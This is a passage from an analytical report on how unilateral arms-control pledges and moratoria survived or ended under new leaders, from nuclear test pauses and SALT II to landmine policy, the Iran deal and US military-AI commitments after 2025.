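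The CTBTO's network recorded two very small events twelve seconds apart that day. Its head, Robert Floyd, said that they were far below the 500-tonne level and that nobody could establish their cause from this data alone, according to the CTBTO. Short-notice site inspections might settle such questions, but the treaty allows them only after it enters into force, and one obstacle to that is that the United States has not ratified it.

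In the model of an inherited promise, the detection probability d is close to 1 for a bomb of military size and close to 0 for an experiment with a yield of a few kilograms. One moratorium therefore covers two promises, and only the promise about large explosions is verifiable. Every government accepts that all five recognised nuclear powers have kept that promise since 1996. The promise about very small explosions depends on trust, which has weakened.

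Better technology could make smaller nuclear tests detectable. The NNSA (2026), the agency responsible for American warheads, announced that the US government set off a chemical explosive underground in Nevada on 30 September 2026 to improve its ability to detect low-yield tests. The experiment imitated a decoupled nuclear blast, according to *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026). Countries could also open their test sites to one another. In 2023 the NNSA's head, Jill Hruby, suggested that American, Russian and Chinese observers watch one another's experiments with radiation detectors, which can show whether a chain reaction has taken place.

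A version of that idea may have come up again. In October 2026 CNN reported that Washington and Beijing had discussed, at China's suggestion, visits to each other's nuclear laboratories, according to CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026). The Russian news site Vesti reported that Mao Ning, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman, then denied that any such talks were taking place.

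### Testing at the end of 2026

The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) reports that the association's director, Daryl Kimball, told diplomats in October 2026 that no state was openly violating the test ban. The United States was therefore still observing its testing pause a year after Trump's order, though its stated commitment was much weaker. According to Kimball, an NNSA planning document from February commits the agency to carrying out the president's testing directive before the end of 2028. In August, Yeaw argued that suspected Chinese tests justified preparing to resume explosions, according to Salem's *Yeaw ties nuclear testing concerns to arms control, modernization* (2026).

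The 1992 prohibition no longer applies, and members of Congress have tried to put the pause back into law. One bill would ban explosive tests and another would require congressional approval for them, according to the Council for a Livable World, a lobby group for arms control.

Russia's foreign ministry said in September that Russia still observed its own moratorium and that Trump's order directly threatened the general moratorium, according to the Russian broadcaster RT. In its coverage of the treaty's thirtieth anniversary, the Russian newspaper Kommersant said the voluntary pause was now in question as well.

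The change of president was only part of the cause. Trump inherited the same pause in 2017 and kept it for four years. Between his two terms, Russia withdrew its ratification of the test ban treaty, China tripled its arsenal, and American officials became more certain that both were cheating. His return to office mattered because he answered those suspicions with a threat to test, which his predecessors had not done despite receiving some of the same intelligence.

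### The short-range weapons that both sides withdrew

On 27 September 1991, a month after a failed coup in Moscow, George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw and destroy all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons, mainly artillery shells and missile warheads. It would also take short-range nuclear weapons off its surface ships and attack submarines. He wanted Soviet warheads out of unstable republics quickly, and a treaty would have taken years. Like Richard Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons in 1969, the decision needed no one's consent. Gorbachev announced similar cuts eight days later, and Yeltsin, as leader of an independent Russia, confirmed and extended them in January 1992.

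These promises became known as the presidential nuclear initiatives. They provided for no inspections or data exchange and did not define what counted as a destroyed warhead. Even so, by the summer of 1992 the American weapons had left Europe, except for a stock of aircraft bombs that Bush had not included, and the Soviet ones had left Ukraine and the other republics for Russia. Other governments could watch trains and ships leave and units disband, but they could not enter the Russian storage sites to see what happened to the weapons there.

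Russian officials later said that Russia had cut its short-range arsenal by three-quarters. In 2004 an American official, Stephen Rademaker, said he was concerned that Russia had not entirely kept its side. The Russian foreign ministry replied that the measures had been taken out of goodwill, not obligation. The Pentagon's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review listed the initiatives among the commitments Russia was violating. Russia had promised to eliminate warheads for short-range ground missiles, but it has built a new generation of such missiles that can carry nuclear weapons. In 2023 Putin announced that he would station some in Belarus.

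The initiatives survived the end of the Soviet Union but eroded slowly, mostly under Putin, as Russia's interests changed. In 1991 both leaders were glad to be rid of these weapons. By 2000 Russia's conventional forces were much weaker than NATO's and its short-range warheads were worth more to it, so it had more to gain from breaking a promise that nobody could check. The same shift had already led Moscow to drop its no-first-use pledge.

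In the United States, Obama's administration retired the nuclear cruise missile that Bush had taken off submarines in 1991, Trump's first administration proposed a new one in 2018, and Biden's tried to cancel it in 2022. Congress refused and passed a law requiring the Pentagon to develop the missile and have it ready by 2034. If the Navy carries it on routine patrols, the United States will have reversed the naval half of Bush's pledge. According to an Arms Control Association bulletin (2026), the Senate Armed Services Committee is also recommending new ground-launched nuclear cruise missiles, which would reverse the land-based half.

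Congress can end a pledge as well as preserve it. Here it overruled a president who wanted to keep the restraint, whereas a domestic anchor is supposed to protect a pledge from a president who dislikes it. No one had ever asked Congress to approve this pledge.

### Satellites

In August 1983 the Soviet leader Yuri Andropov told visiting American senators that his country would not be the first to put anti-satellite weapons into space, as long as others refrained. Andropov died six months later, but his successors, Konstantin Chernenko and then Mikhail Gorbachev, kept the pause. Gorbachev kept it even after an American fighter destroyed an old satellite with a missile in September 1985, a test that the Soviet government had said would free it from its promise. The Soviet pause may have had some effect on American policy. Late that year Congress barred further American tests against objects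 in space while the pause lasted, and the Pentagon cancelled the missile in 1988.

The pledge lasted through two successions and seems to have lapsed, without anyone revoking it, after the Soviet Union collapsed. China destroyed one of its own satellites in 2007, the United States one in 2008 and India one in 2019. In November 2021 Russia blew up a dead Soviet satellite, creating more than 1,500 pieces of trackable debris and forcing the crew of the International Space Station to take shelter.

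Vice-President Kamala Harris answered in April 2022 with a promise that the United States would not conduct destructive tests of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles, which are fired from the ground, the sea or an aircraft straight at a target in orbit. More than thirty-five countries have made the same promise, including Britain, Japan, South Korea and every member of the European Union. Russia, China and India, the three other countries that have destroyed satellites this way, have not made it.

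The United States could not secretly break its pledge not to conduct destructive anti-satellite missile tests, because radars in many countries would track the debris. The Pentagon gave up almost nothing by keeping the pledge, since the United States had shown in 2008 that it could hit a satellite, and it has more satellites to lose to debris than any other country. However, the pledge has no meetings or staff to sustain it, and Kamala Harris, whom Trump beat in 2024, announced it as vice-president.

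His administration does not appear to have withdrawn the promise, but has not emphasised it either. Its plans may include weapons that the promise does not cover. The Pentagon wants interceptors in orbit as part of Golden Dome, a missile defence system. Twelve companies competing to build them have passed a first milestone, and flight tests are due in 2027 and 2028, according to the Arms Control Association's bulletin. A weapon that can hit a missile from orbit could probably also hit a satellite, and using it that way would not count as a direct-ascent test because the weapon would already be in space.

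### A moratorium that ended without a new leader

The United States left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in August 2019, saying that Russia had broken it by deploying a forbidden cruise missile. The treaty had banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Putin declared a moratorium, under which Russia would not deploy such missiles in any region until the United States did. NATO dismissed the moratorium because it believed Russia had already deployed the forbidden missile. If NATO was right, Russia was breaking the moratorium from the day it was declared. In 2020 Putin offered mutual inspections, but nothing came of the offer.

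In April 2024 the United States sent a launcher for intermediate-range missiles to the Philippines for an exercise and left it there. In July the United States and Germany announced that such missiles would be deployed in Germany from 2026. In November Russia fired a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. On 4 August 2025 the Russian foreign ministry announced that Russia no longer considered itself bound by its moratorium.

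A change of leader does not explain why Russia ended its moratorium. Putin was in power throughout, and although the American presidency changed hands twice, the American launcher reached the Philippines under Biden and stayed there under Trump. Russia's stated reason was the American deployments, but the war had also given it a strong interest in using these missiles, and it would probably have wanted the freedom to do so even without the deployments.

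### What ended them

The table sets the cases against the six conditions from the model.

| Moratorium | Low cost | Visible | Reciprocal | Machinery | Domestic anchor | No strong tie to a leader or party | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests, 1958–61 | No | Mostly | Yes | Talks only | No | Partly | Khrushchev ended it |
| Soviet tests, 1985–87 | No | Yes | No | Hardly any | No | No | Gorbachev ended it |
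| French tests, 1992–95 | No | Yes | Partly | No | No | No | Chirac ended it |
| US and Russian tests since the early 1990s | Yes | Above about 500 tonnes | Yes | Yes | In the US, until 1998 | Yes | Holds openly, under threat |
| Short-range nuclear withdrawals, 1991–92 | At first | Partly | At first | No | No | Yes | Eroding on both sides |
| Soviet anti-satellite pause, 1983 | Partly | Yes | From late 1985 | No | No | Yes | Lapsed |
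| US anti-satellite pledge, 2022 | Yes | Yes | Not with Russia or China | No | No | No | Apparently not withdrawn |
| Russian missiles, 2019–25 | No | Partly | Disputed | No | No | No | Putin's government ended it |

Governments announced the end of four of these moratoria, but only the French one was ended by a new leader. In another case, North Korea's Kim Jong Un suspended nuclear and long-range missile tests in April 2018, said at the start of 2020 that he no longer felt bound by the suspension, and launched a long-range missile again in 2022. He has not held a nuclear test since 2017.

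Counting when moratoria ended exaggerates how safe a change of leader is. Most years have no change of leader, so most endings would fall in ordinary years even if transitions were dangerous. The twelve transfers of power since 1990 are better evidence, but they are not independent, since each country's pause gave the others a reason to continue. A single American test explosion could end several of these pauses within months.

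The first column matches the outcomes more closely than any other. The four moratoria with an announced end all ruled out something that the armed forces or weapons scientists badly wanted, and three of them ended under the leader who had accepted that restriction. The governments whose moratoria lasted longest either had a substitute, as American weapons scientists did, or had little use for the weapon. But what a government gives up by keeping a pledge can change even if the pledge does not. Russia's short-range warheads were a burden in 1991 and an asset ten years later, and no new text or vote marked the change.

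## Which pledges did successors drop or rivals quietly break?

A pledge between rivals can fail because a new leader dislikes it, or because a government secretly breaks it without a change of leadership. Leaders normally announce that they are dropping a pledge, so the other side can respond within days, but a rival unaware of a secret breach may keep its own half of the bargain for years. American landmine policy and the 2015 Iran nuclear deal failed in public, after elections. The Soviet biological weapons programme was a secret breach, and Chinese hacking after 2015 probably was too. The SALT II limits on nuclear forces fit neither description well, because Ronald Reagan inherited them, kept them for more than five years and then abandoned them himself.

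### A new landmine policy for each party

In 1994 the United States became the first country to call for the eventual elimination of anti-personnel mines, according to Human Rights Watch, which campaigned against them. Bill Clinton did not sign the 1997 Ottawa Convention banning them because it would have stopped American forces from using mines to defend South Korea. In 1998 he set a goal of joining by 2006 if the Pentagon had found alternatives. Every change of party in the White House since then has led to a new policy, as the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Anti-Personnel Landmine Use Policy* (2024) and a later Pentagon memorandum show.

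| Date | President | Months in office | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2004 | Bush (Republican) | 37 | Dropped the goal of joining the treaty and allowed self-destructing mines anywhere |
| June 2014 | Obama (Democrat) | 65 | Stopped buying anti-personnel mines, then limited their use to Korea |
| January 2020 | Trump (Republican) | 36 | Cancelled Obama's limits |
| June 2022 | Biden (Democrat) | 17 | Restored limits much like Obama's |
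| December 2025 | Trump (Republican) | 10 | Cancelled Biden's limits |

The delay has shrunk from more than five years to ten months, probably because each party can now reuse its own old text. In December 2025 the Department of War (2025), Trump's new name for the Defense Department, let regional commanders use mines when "necessary for mission success in major contingencies or other exceptional circumstances". The 2020 policy used the same words.

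The Pentagon and Human Rights Watch disagree about how useful the mines are and how dangerous they remain. The Department of Defense's *Landmine Policy* (2020) argued that mines let outnumbered troops slow an attacker, and that Obama's limits had left a critical gap. It put the chance of an American mine staying live after its set time at six in a million. Human Rights Watch's *Q&A* (2004) reported that two to five per cent of self-destruct mechanisms fail. Both figures could be right, because a mine that fails to self-destruct is supposed to go dead later. American forces scattered 117,634 mines in the 1991 Gulf War. At Human Rights Watch's rate, between 2,400 and 5,900 of them would have failed to self-destruct. At the Pentagon's rate, probably none would still have been live, but deminers would have had to treat every unexploded mine as live.

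American conduct changed much less than American policy. Abramson (2026) reports in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* that the United States produced no new anti-personnel mines over these years and used them in only one incident, in Afghanistan in 2002. The clearest breach came in November 2024, when Biden, who supported the restriction, agreed to send anti-personnel mines to Ukraine. The Stimson Center's *Biden's Disturbing Legacy on Landmines* calls this a violation of his own policy, while his officials called it a limited exception.

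Conduct may have changed too. Human Rights Watch's *Letter to Secretary Hegseth on US Landmines in Iran* (2026) cites images suggesting that American forces scattered anti-vehicle mines near Iranian villages in March 2026. Biden's policy did not cover anti-vehicle mines, but the system that drops them is designed to drop anti-personnel mines too. Human Rights Watch asked whether the Pentagon had used both types and what its current policy was. The previous December, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered officials to recommend a permanent policy within 90 days, with interim rules until he signed one.

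In the model of an inherited promise, R and P are nearly equal in this case. Russia and China never joined the treaty and gave up nothing in return for American restraint, so a president who cancelled it lost little beyond the goodwill of allies and campaigners. Keeping it brought little military benefit either, so presidents decided according to party loyalty.

Some restrictions outlasted the policy reversals. Congress had banned exports of anti-personnel mines in 1992, and Human Rights Watch noted in 2004 that Bush could not overturn a law by directive. Bush's own promise to stop using mines that lack self-destruct devices after 2010 has survived four changes of party in the White House and is in Hegseth's interim rules. Keeping it requires almost no sacrifice, because by 2020 the Pentagon had no such mines in its operational stocks.

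States have also withdrawn from a binding treaty, the Ottawa Convention. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left in December 2025, and Finland and Poland gave notice that they would follow. All five cited Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

### Why inspections did not save the Iran deal

Unlike American landmine policy, the Iran nuclear deal had other parties and detailed limits. In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union to cap its uranium enrichment at 3.67 per cent and its stockpile of enriched uranium at 300 kilograms. In exchange, the others lifted many of their sanctions. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, monitored Iran's enrichment plants closely.

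The risk that a later president would drop the deal was clear in advance. Four months before the deal, 47 Republican senators told Iran's leaders in an open letter that the next president could revoke it "with the stroke of a pen". In September the House of Representatives voted against the deal. In the Senate, 58 members tried to force a vote on rejecting it, two short of the number needed.

That November the State Department wrote to Mike Pompeo, a Republican congressman, that the deal was not a treaty, an executive agreement or even a signed document. It said that success would depend on verification and on America's ability to restore sanctions, as TheBlaze's *State Department Says Iran Nuke Deal Never Signed* (2015) quoted the letter. That was a reasonable view of how to hold Iran to the deal, but it did not address how Iran could hold the United States to it. Opponents of the deal later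 used the letter, for example in National Review's *A Trip Down Memory Lane*, to argue that Washington had never made a binding commitment. Pompeo was Trump's secretary of state by the time the United States withdrew on 8 May 2018.

The inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was within the limits, and the Trump administration itself certified Iran's compliance to Congress twice in 2017. Trump objected that the main limits would expire and that the deal ignored Iran's missiles and its support for armed groups. He also pointed to documents Israel had published a week earlier, which showed that Iran had lied about its past work on a bomb, most of it from before 2003. Inspections could not have resolved these complaints, because they were about what the deal allowed.

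Inspections made it nearly certain that Iran would be caught if it cheated, but they did not change what an American president expected to gain by leaving the nuclear deal, which for Trump included keeping a campaign promise. The American breach was completely visible, but this did not deter it because none of the other parties could penalize the United States much.

Iran stayed within the deal's limits for about a year after the US withdrawal and began to exceed them in July 2019. By April 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 per cent. Biden wanted to revive the deal, but Iranian negotiators asked for a guarantee that no later president would withdraw again. He could not give one, and this became an obstacle to reviving the deal.

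### SALT II and the 131st bomber

Reagan disliked SALT II much as Trump disliked the Iran deal, and SALT II was no more legally binding. Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed the treaty in 1979, but Carter asked the Senate to delay considering it after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. In 1980 both leaders said they would comply as long as the other side did, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*. Reagan renewed the American pledge in May 1982. He later said in a statement published by the Reagan Library (1986) that he had wanted an atmosphere of mutual restraint for new arms talks. The Soviet pledge lasted through the deaths of Brezhnev, Yuri Andropov and Konstantin Chernenko.

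One of the treaty's limits allowed each side 1,320 multiple-warhead missiles and bombers armed with cruise missiles. The limit did little to constrain the United States until the mid-1980s, when new Trident submarines, with 24 missiles each, and B-52 bombers refitted for cruise missiles began to use up the remaining allowance. In June 1985 Reagan chose to stay within the limit by dismantling an older Poseidon submarine, which carried 16 missiles. *Statement by Principal Deputy Press Secretary Speakes* (1986) described this as going "the extra mile".

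On 27 May 1986 Reagan announced that future decisions about nuclear forces would depend on the Soviet threat and no longer on SALT. By then he had sent Congress three reports accusing Moscow of breaking its arms control commitments. But he also decided to retire two more Poseidon submarines, which kept the United States in what the Los Angeles Times (1986) called "technical compliance" for several more months. The United States exceeded the SALT limit on 28 November, when the air force deployed its 131st bomber with cruise missiles.

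If the 131st bomber took the total past the SALT II limit of 1,320, the United States had 1,190 multiple-warhead missiles. Scrapping one more Poseidon submarine would have made room for sixteen more bombers under the limit. Officials had considered such compensating cuts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Reagan Decides to Break SALT II Limit on Friday*, but Reagan decided against them.

Reagan's national security adviser, John Poindexter, summarised the grounds for leaving SALT II in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*. The Senate had never ratified the treaty, it would have expired anyway at the end of 1985, and the Soviet Union had violated it. The lack of ratification cannot have tipped the decision, because the treaty was also unratified in 1982. By 1986, however, American officials had become convinced that Moscow was cheating, particularly with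 a new mobile missile that Soviet officials described as a permitted update of an old one. Staying under the limit now also meant scrapping usable submarines year after year for a treaty whose end date had passed.

Domestic politics affected when Reagan broke the limit more than whether he did. In another memorandum, Poindexter warned him that breaking it just before the November elections would turn a technical question into a partisan one, and that waiting would do no significant military harm. The bomber entered service 24 days after the elections.

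Fifteen senators from both parties had urged Reagan to keep to the treaty. John Chafee, a Republican, said the administration had given Moscow an excuse to resume a missile race, according to the Los Angeles Times' *B-52 Deployment Breaks SALT Pact*. But Moscow said it would stay within the limits for the time being. Reagan (1986) had already promised congressional leaders that, unless the threat changed significantly, he would not deploy more strategic missiles and bombers, or more missile warheads, than the Soviet Union did. In 1991 the two countries signed START, a treaty with lower limits and inspections.

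### The hacking promise of 2015

In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that neither government would conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for its own companies. The promise did not cover spying for national security, which both countries continued. Neither side could inspect the other, but private firms that investigate hacks could count them.

In the best-known count, released in June 2016, the American security company FireEye recorded more than 70 intrusions by China-based groups in April 2014 and fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported that security executives and government advisers had concluded that China seemed to be keeping its word.

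According to FireEye's *Red Line Drawn*, the decline in Chinese intrusions began in earnest in mid-2014, more than a year before the promise. Intrusions dropped again just before Xi's visit to Washington, possibly to avoid bad publicity. After the summit, 13 suspected China-based groups still broke into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan.

The timing fits other causes at least as well. In May 2014 the US Justice Department had charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies, and the official who oversaw the case presented it as the turning point, according to MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks*. Xi was also reorganising the armed forces and punishing corruption, which probably stopped some officers from hacking for private customers.

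A fall in detected intrusions can also exaggerate the fall in real ones. Suppose FireEye detected half of all intrusions in 2014 but only a tenth in 2016, because the hackers had become more careful. A drop from 70 detected intrusions to 5 would then mean a drop from 140 real ones to 50, a fall of 64 per cent rather than 93. Much of the hacking did move from the army to the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service, whose hackers were generally harder to detect.

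After the American presidency changed, both governments still endorsed the promise, and for a short time officials kept meeting about it. They had met three times under Obama to review it. In October 2017, Trump's officials and their Chinese counterparts held talks under a new name and said that both countries would continue to carry it out.

In March 2018 the US Trade Representative concluded after an investigation that Chinese hacking of American companies had continued. In November Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said that China was "well beyond the bounds" of the agreement. In December the Justice Department charged two Chinese men with stealing data from more than 45 companies and government agencies on behalf of the Ministry of State Security. China denied all the accusations.

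The trade investigation was the legal basis for Trump's tariffs, so its findings suited the administration. The criminal charges are stronger evidence because they described specific hackers and victims. They also traced part of the campaign back to about 2014, so worsening relations under Trump cannot fully explain it, and Xi, who made the promise, was in power throughout.

The wording made a breach hard to prove. The leaders had forbidden only theft for commercial advantage, but a stolen aircraft engine design could help either an air force or an airliner manufacturer. Investigators could often trace an intrusion to a group in China, but they usually had to guess who would use the files.

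### Biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and confine its research to defence. Three months later he extended the pledge to toxins. His advisers considered the weapons slow and unpredictable, of little use to a country with nuclear weapons, and dangerously cheap for other countries to copy. The army destroyed its stocks, and no later president has reversed the decision. Despite the order, CIA officers kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin, as a Senate committee revealed in 1975.

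Nixon's decision helped lead to the Biological Weapons Convention, which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed in April 1972. It came into force in March 1975. The convention forbids countries to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons but does not provide for inspections.

The Soviet government was soon breaking the Biological Weapons Convention on a large scale. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* describes five military laboratories and nearly 50 other institutes and factories. They worked under the cover of the Academy of Sciences, two ministries and a supposedly civilian drug company, Biopreparat. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the programme employed between 25,000 and 32,000 people at its peak and stockpiled at least twenty tons of dried smallpox.

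Some of the more frightening details are doubtful because much of the evidence comes from people in the civilian half of the Soviet biological weapons program, who lacked the clearance to know the generals' plans. The Federation of American Scientists' account mentions missile warheads with cooling systems to protect the germs. But according to the federation's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the standard 900-page history found that no delivery system for the SS-18 intercontinental missile was ever completed or tested.

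The first strong clue came from an accident in April 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. American officials suspected the truth, but Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and outsiders could not prove otherwise. In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's main institutes, sought asylum at the British embassy in Paris. According to the Federation of American Scientists, he revealed a programme ten times larger than American or British intelligence had estimated. Ken Alibek, a second senior defector, supplied more information in 1992, the year Boris Yeltsin's government acknowledged the programme.

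Pasechnik defected more than fourteen years after the treaty entered into force. If the chance of discovery had been a steady one in twenty each year, the programme would have had roughly even odds of staying hidden that long, though a single case cannot establish the rate. The programme employed tens of thousands of people but was not visible from outside because its buildings looked like vaccine plants, and some of them did make vaccines.

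Brezhnev's government both signed the Biological Weapons Convention and broke it, so the breach did not depend on a change of leader. Andropov, Chernenko and Gorbachev then inherited the secret weapons programme, with its institutes and budgets. Staff and funding help a policy outlast a leader, and this programme had far more of both than most pledges do.

Soviet leaders also risked little by cheating. The United States had given up the weapons before the treaty existed because it judged that they were not worth having, so it was unlikely to rebuild them as punishment, and it did not do so after Sverdlovsk. That judgement made the renunciation easy for American presidents to keep, but it also left the Soviet Union with little incentive to comply.

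Soviet scientists could not check American conduct either. Alibek wrote that he believed the United States had a secret programme too, until he toured American sites in December 1991 and found them abandoned or converted. The history of the Soviet programme still leaves open why Soviet leaders wanted the weapons and whom they meant to attack.

The exposure of violations did not lead to inspections. Negotiators spent years on a protocol that would have added inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, but George W. Bush's administration rejected the draft in 2001. It argued that inspectors would miss determined cheats while exposing the secrets of American drug companies and biodefence laboratories.

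## What happened to American commitments on military AI after January 2025?

When Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, he inherited two American commitments on military AI from Joe Biden. One was the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a non-binding statement that Biden's State Department wrote in 2023 and persuaded more than fifty other countries to endorse. The other was Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's internal rule on autonomous weapons, which dates from Barack Obama's first term. Neither gave other countries any right to inspect, and Trump could have cancelled either by himself.

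Trump does not seem to have cancelled either the Declaration or the directive. American officials stopped holding the Declaration's meetings in 2025, and by that autumn they were voting at the UN against resolutions much like ones they had supported a year earlier. Biden's version of the directive was still in force in June 2026, when Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite it. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a replacement by early December.

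### The Political Declaration

The State Department published a first version of the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023, at an international summit on military AI in The Hague, and a final version that November. The final version has ten measures. Governments that endorse it agree to review the legality of military AI, have senior officials oversee the riskiest uses, train operators not to trust the software too readily, test systems throughout their service life, and be able to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly. A careful army would probably do most of this anyway, and none of the measures bans any weapon.

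Diplomats removed the two passages closest to a human-control pledge when they revised the text. The February version said states should keep humans in control of every action critical to a decision on using nuclear weapons, which the November version omits. The February version also said personnel should exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", but the November version says only that they should exercise "appropriate care". It mentions human authority mainly in the preamble, which places military AI within a responsible human chain of command. A government could therefore field a weapon that chooses its own targets and still comply, as long as lawyers had reviewed it, engineers had tested it and soldiers understood it.

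By late November 2024 the State Department listed 58 endorsing countries, including the United States. Most were American allies and partners, such as Britain, Japan, South Korea and Ukraine. Neither China nor Russia is on the official list. At least one online reference counts China as an endorser, probably because China endorsed a separate and vaguer document, the Call to Action, at the same Hague summit. The Declaration was therefore never a pledge between rivals, and China and Russia had no matching commitment to withdraw if the United States lost interest.

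The endorsing states held a plenary meeting at the University of Maryland in March 2024 and set up three working groups. The United States and Bahrain led the group on assurance, meaning testing and other evidence that a system works as intended. Canada and Portugal led the accountability group, and Austria led the oversight group. According to Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*, this process stopped with the change of administration in 2025.

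Washington does not appear to have announced a withdrawal from the Declaration, and it did not need to. The Declaration has no expiry date or exit procedure, so a government that loses interest can stop organising meetings. But the endorsers had also promised to keep discussing how to use military AI responsibly, so halting the meetings arguably broke that promise. In 1980 a Pentagon lawyer could warn that skipping the yearly naval review would breach the Incidents at Sea agreement. An official who wanted to save the Declaration's meetings in 2025 had a much weaker argument, because the promise to keep talking set no date and had no legal force.

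### Summits with and without Washington

The Hague summit was the first in the REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain) series, which the Netherlands and South Korea started. The United States took an active part in the first two meetings. At the second, in Seoul in September 2024, more than 60 countries endorsed a 20-point Blueprint for Action. China refused, mainly because the text called for human involvement in decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Just Security. Two months later, Xi Jinping and Biden affirmed much the same principle in Lima, so Beijing may have objected more to the forum or the wording than to the idea.

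The third summit was in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026. Only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed its closing document, at least 25 fewer than in Seoul. The United States and China were among the 50 that did not sign.

The American absence followed a change of president, but China signed in 2023 and then refused in 2024 and 2026 with Xi in power throughout.

### From yes to no at the United Nations

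The UN General Assembly has voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. A yes vote is easy to cast but puts a government's position on record. The disarmament committee votes first, and the whole Assembly confirms the result some weeks later. The table gives the committee votes. The 2023 figures come from the United Nations, the 2024 figures from Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024), and the 2025 figures from Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

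| Year | For | Against | Abstaining | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | For |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | For |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Against |

The full Assembly adopted the 2025 resolution by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. Few other states followed the American reversal. In 2026 the number of votes in favour in the committee rose again, to 163, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

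The United States also changed its vote on a separate resolution about military AI in general, which the hosts of the REAIM summits had brought to the UN. It voted for the resolution in 2024 and against it in 2025, when Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia also voted no, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The Assembly adopted the 2025 resolution by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions.

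The resolution only authorised three days of informal discussion in Geneva in June 2026 and asked UN staff to write a summary. American diplomats nevertheless said it could lead to a global regime with centralised control over a critical technology and over American forces. They added that settling the future of AI at the UN would grossly violate national sovereignty and stifle innovation.

The American worry about where such talks could lead had some basis, though. Just Security, which supports the process, wrote that the meeting might prepare the way for a formal UN working group, and that a binding text is probably easier to adopt through the Assembly, which does not need consensus. A government that never wants binding rules on military AI therefore has a reason to oppose even a harmless first meeting, but if binding rules were its only worry, it could have abstained, or voted yes and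 stated its limits.

The new administration was hostile to international rules in general. Its National Defense Strategy describes the "rules-based international order" as a "cloud-castle" abstraction. In autumn 2025, Mexico introduced a resolution on the risks of putting AI into nuclear command systems. No nuclear-armed state supported it, so the United States voted much as its rivals did.

The new president may account for only part of the change, because Biden's government did not want a treaty on autonomous weapons either. In December 2024 Human Rights Watch named the United States, India, Israel and Russia as countries that had used the consensus rule in Geneva to prevent progress. A Democratic administration might also have hesitated over the 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons, which moved closer to a treaty by asking the Geneva group to complete the elements of an instrument "with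 a view to future negotiations".

The Biden administration opposed binding rules on military AI and promoted voluntary ones as an alternative. After January 2025, the Trump administration still opposed binding rules but stopped leading the work on voluntary ones.

### Geneva, November 2026

The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text. In September 2026, American and Russian opposition was already raising doubts about the outcome (Le Poidevin, 2026, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*). On 4 November, twelve days before the main conference opened, the United States submitted a paper proposing five more years of work on a non-binding instrument.

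Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, gives the American reasons for opposing a ban. The United States argues that the law of war already applies to autonomous weapons, and that a treaty would create a separate legal regime for the countries that ratify it. It says governments can adopt voluntary rules sooner than a treaty and update them as the technology changes. It also argues that nobody has shown these weapons to be inherently indiscriminate, and that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians.

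The last point is the strongest, since a missile that recognises it is off course and aborts is safer for bystanders than a shell that cannot. But a treaty could permit such functions and still limit weapons that hunt people without supervision, so opponents of a treaty have to show more than that. The argument about speed also looks weaker after what happened to the Political Declaration. The State Department took only nine months to go from its first draft to a final text with dozens of endorsers, but the meetings stopped less than two years later.

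Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed negotiating a binding protocol. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that, partway through the conference, campaigners counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating one. Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and kept out observers, including the European Union, so delegates continued in informal meetings. *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Politico report in which two EU diplomats said that the United States, Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules.

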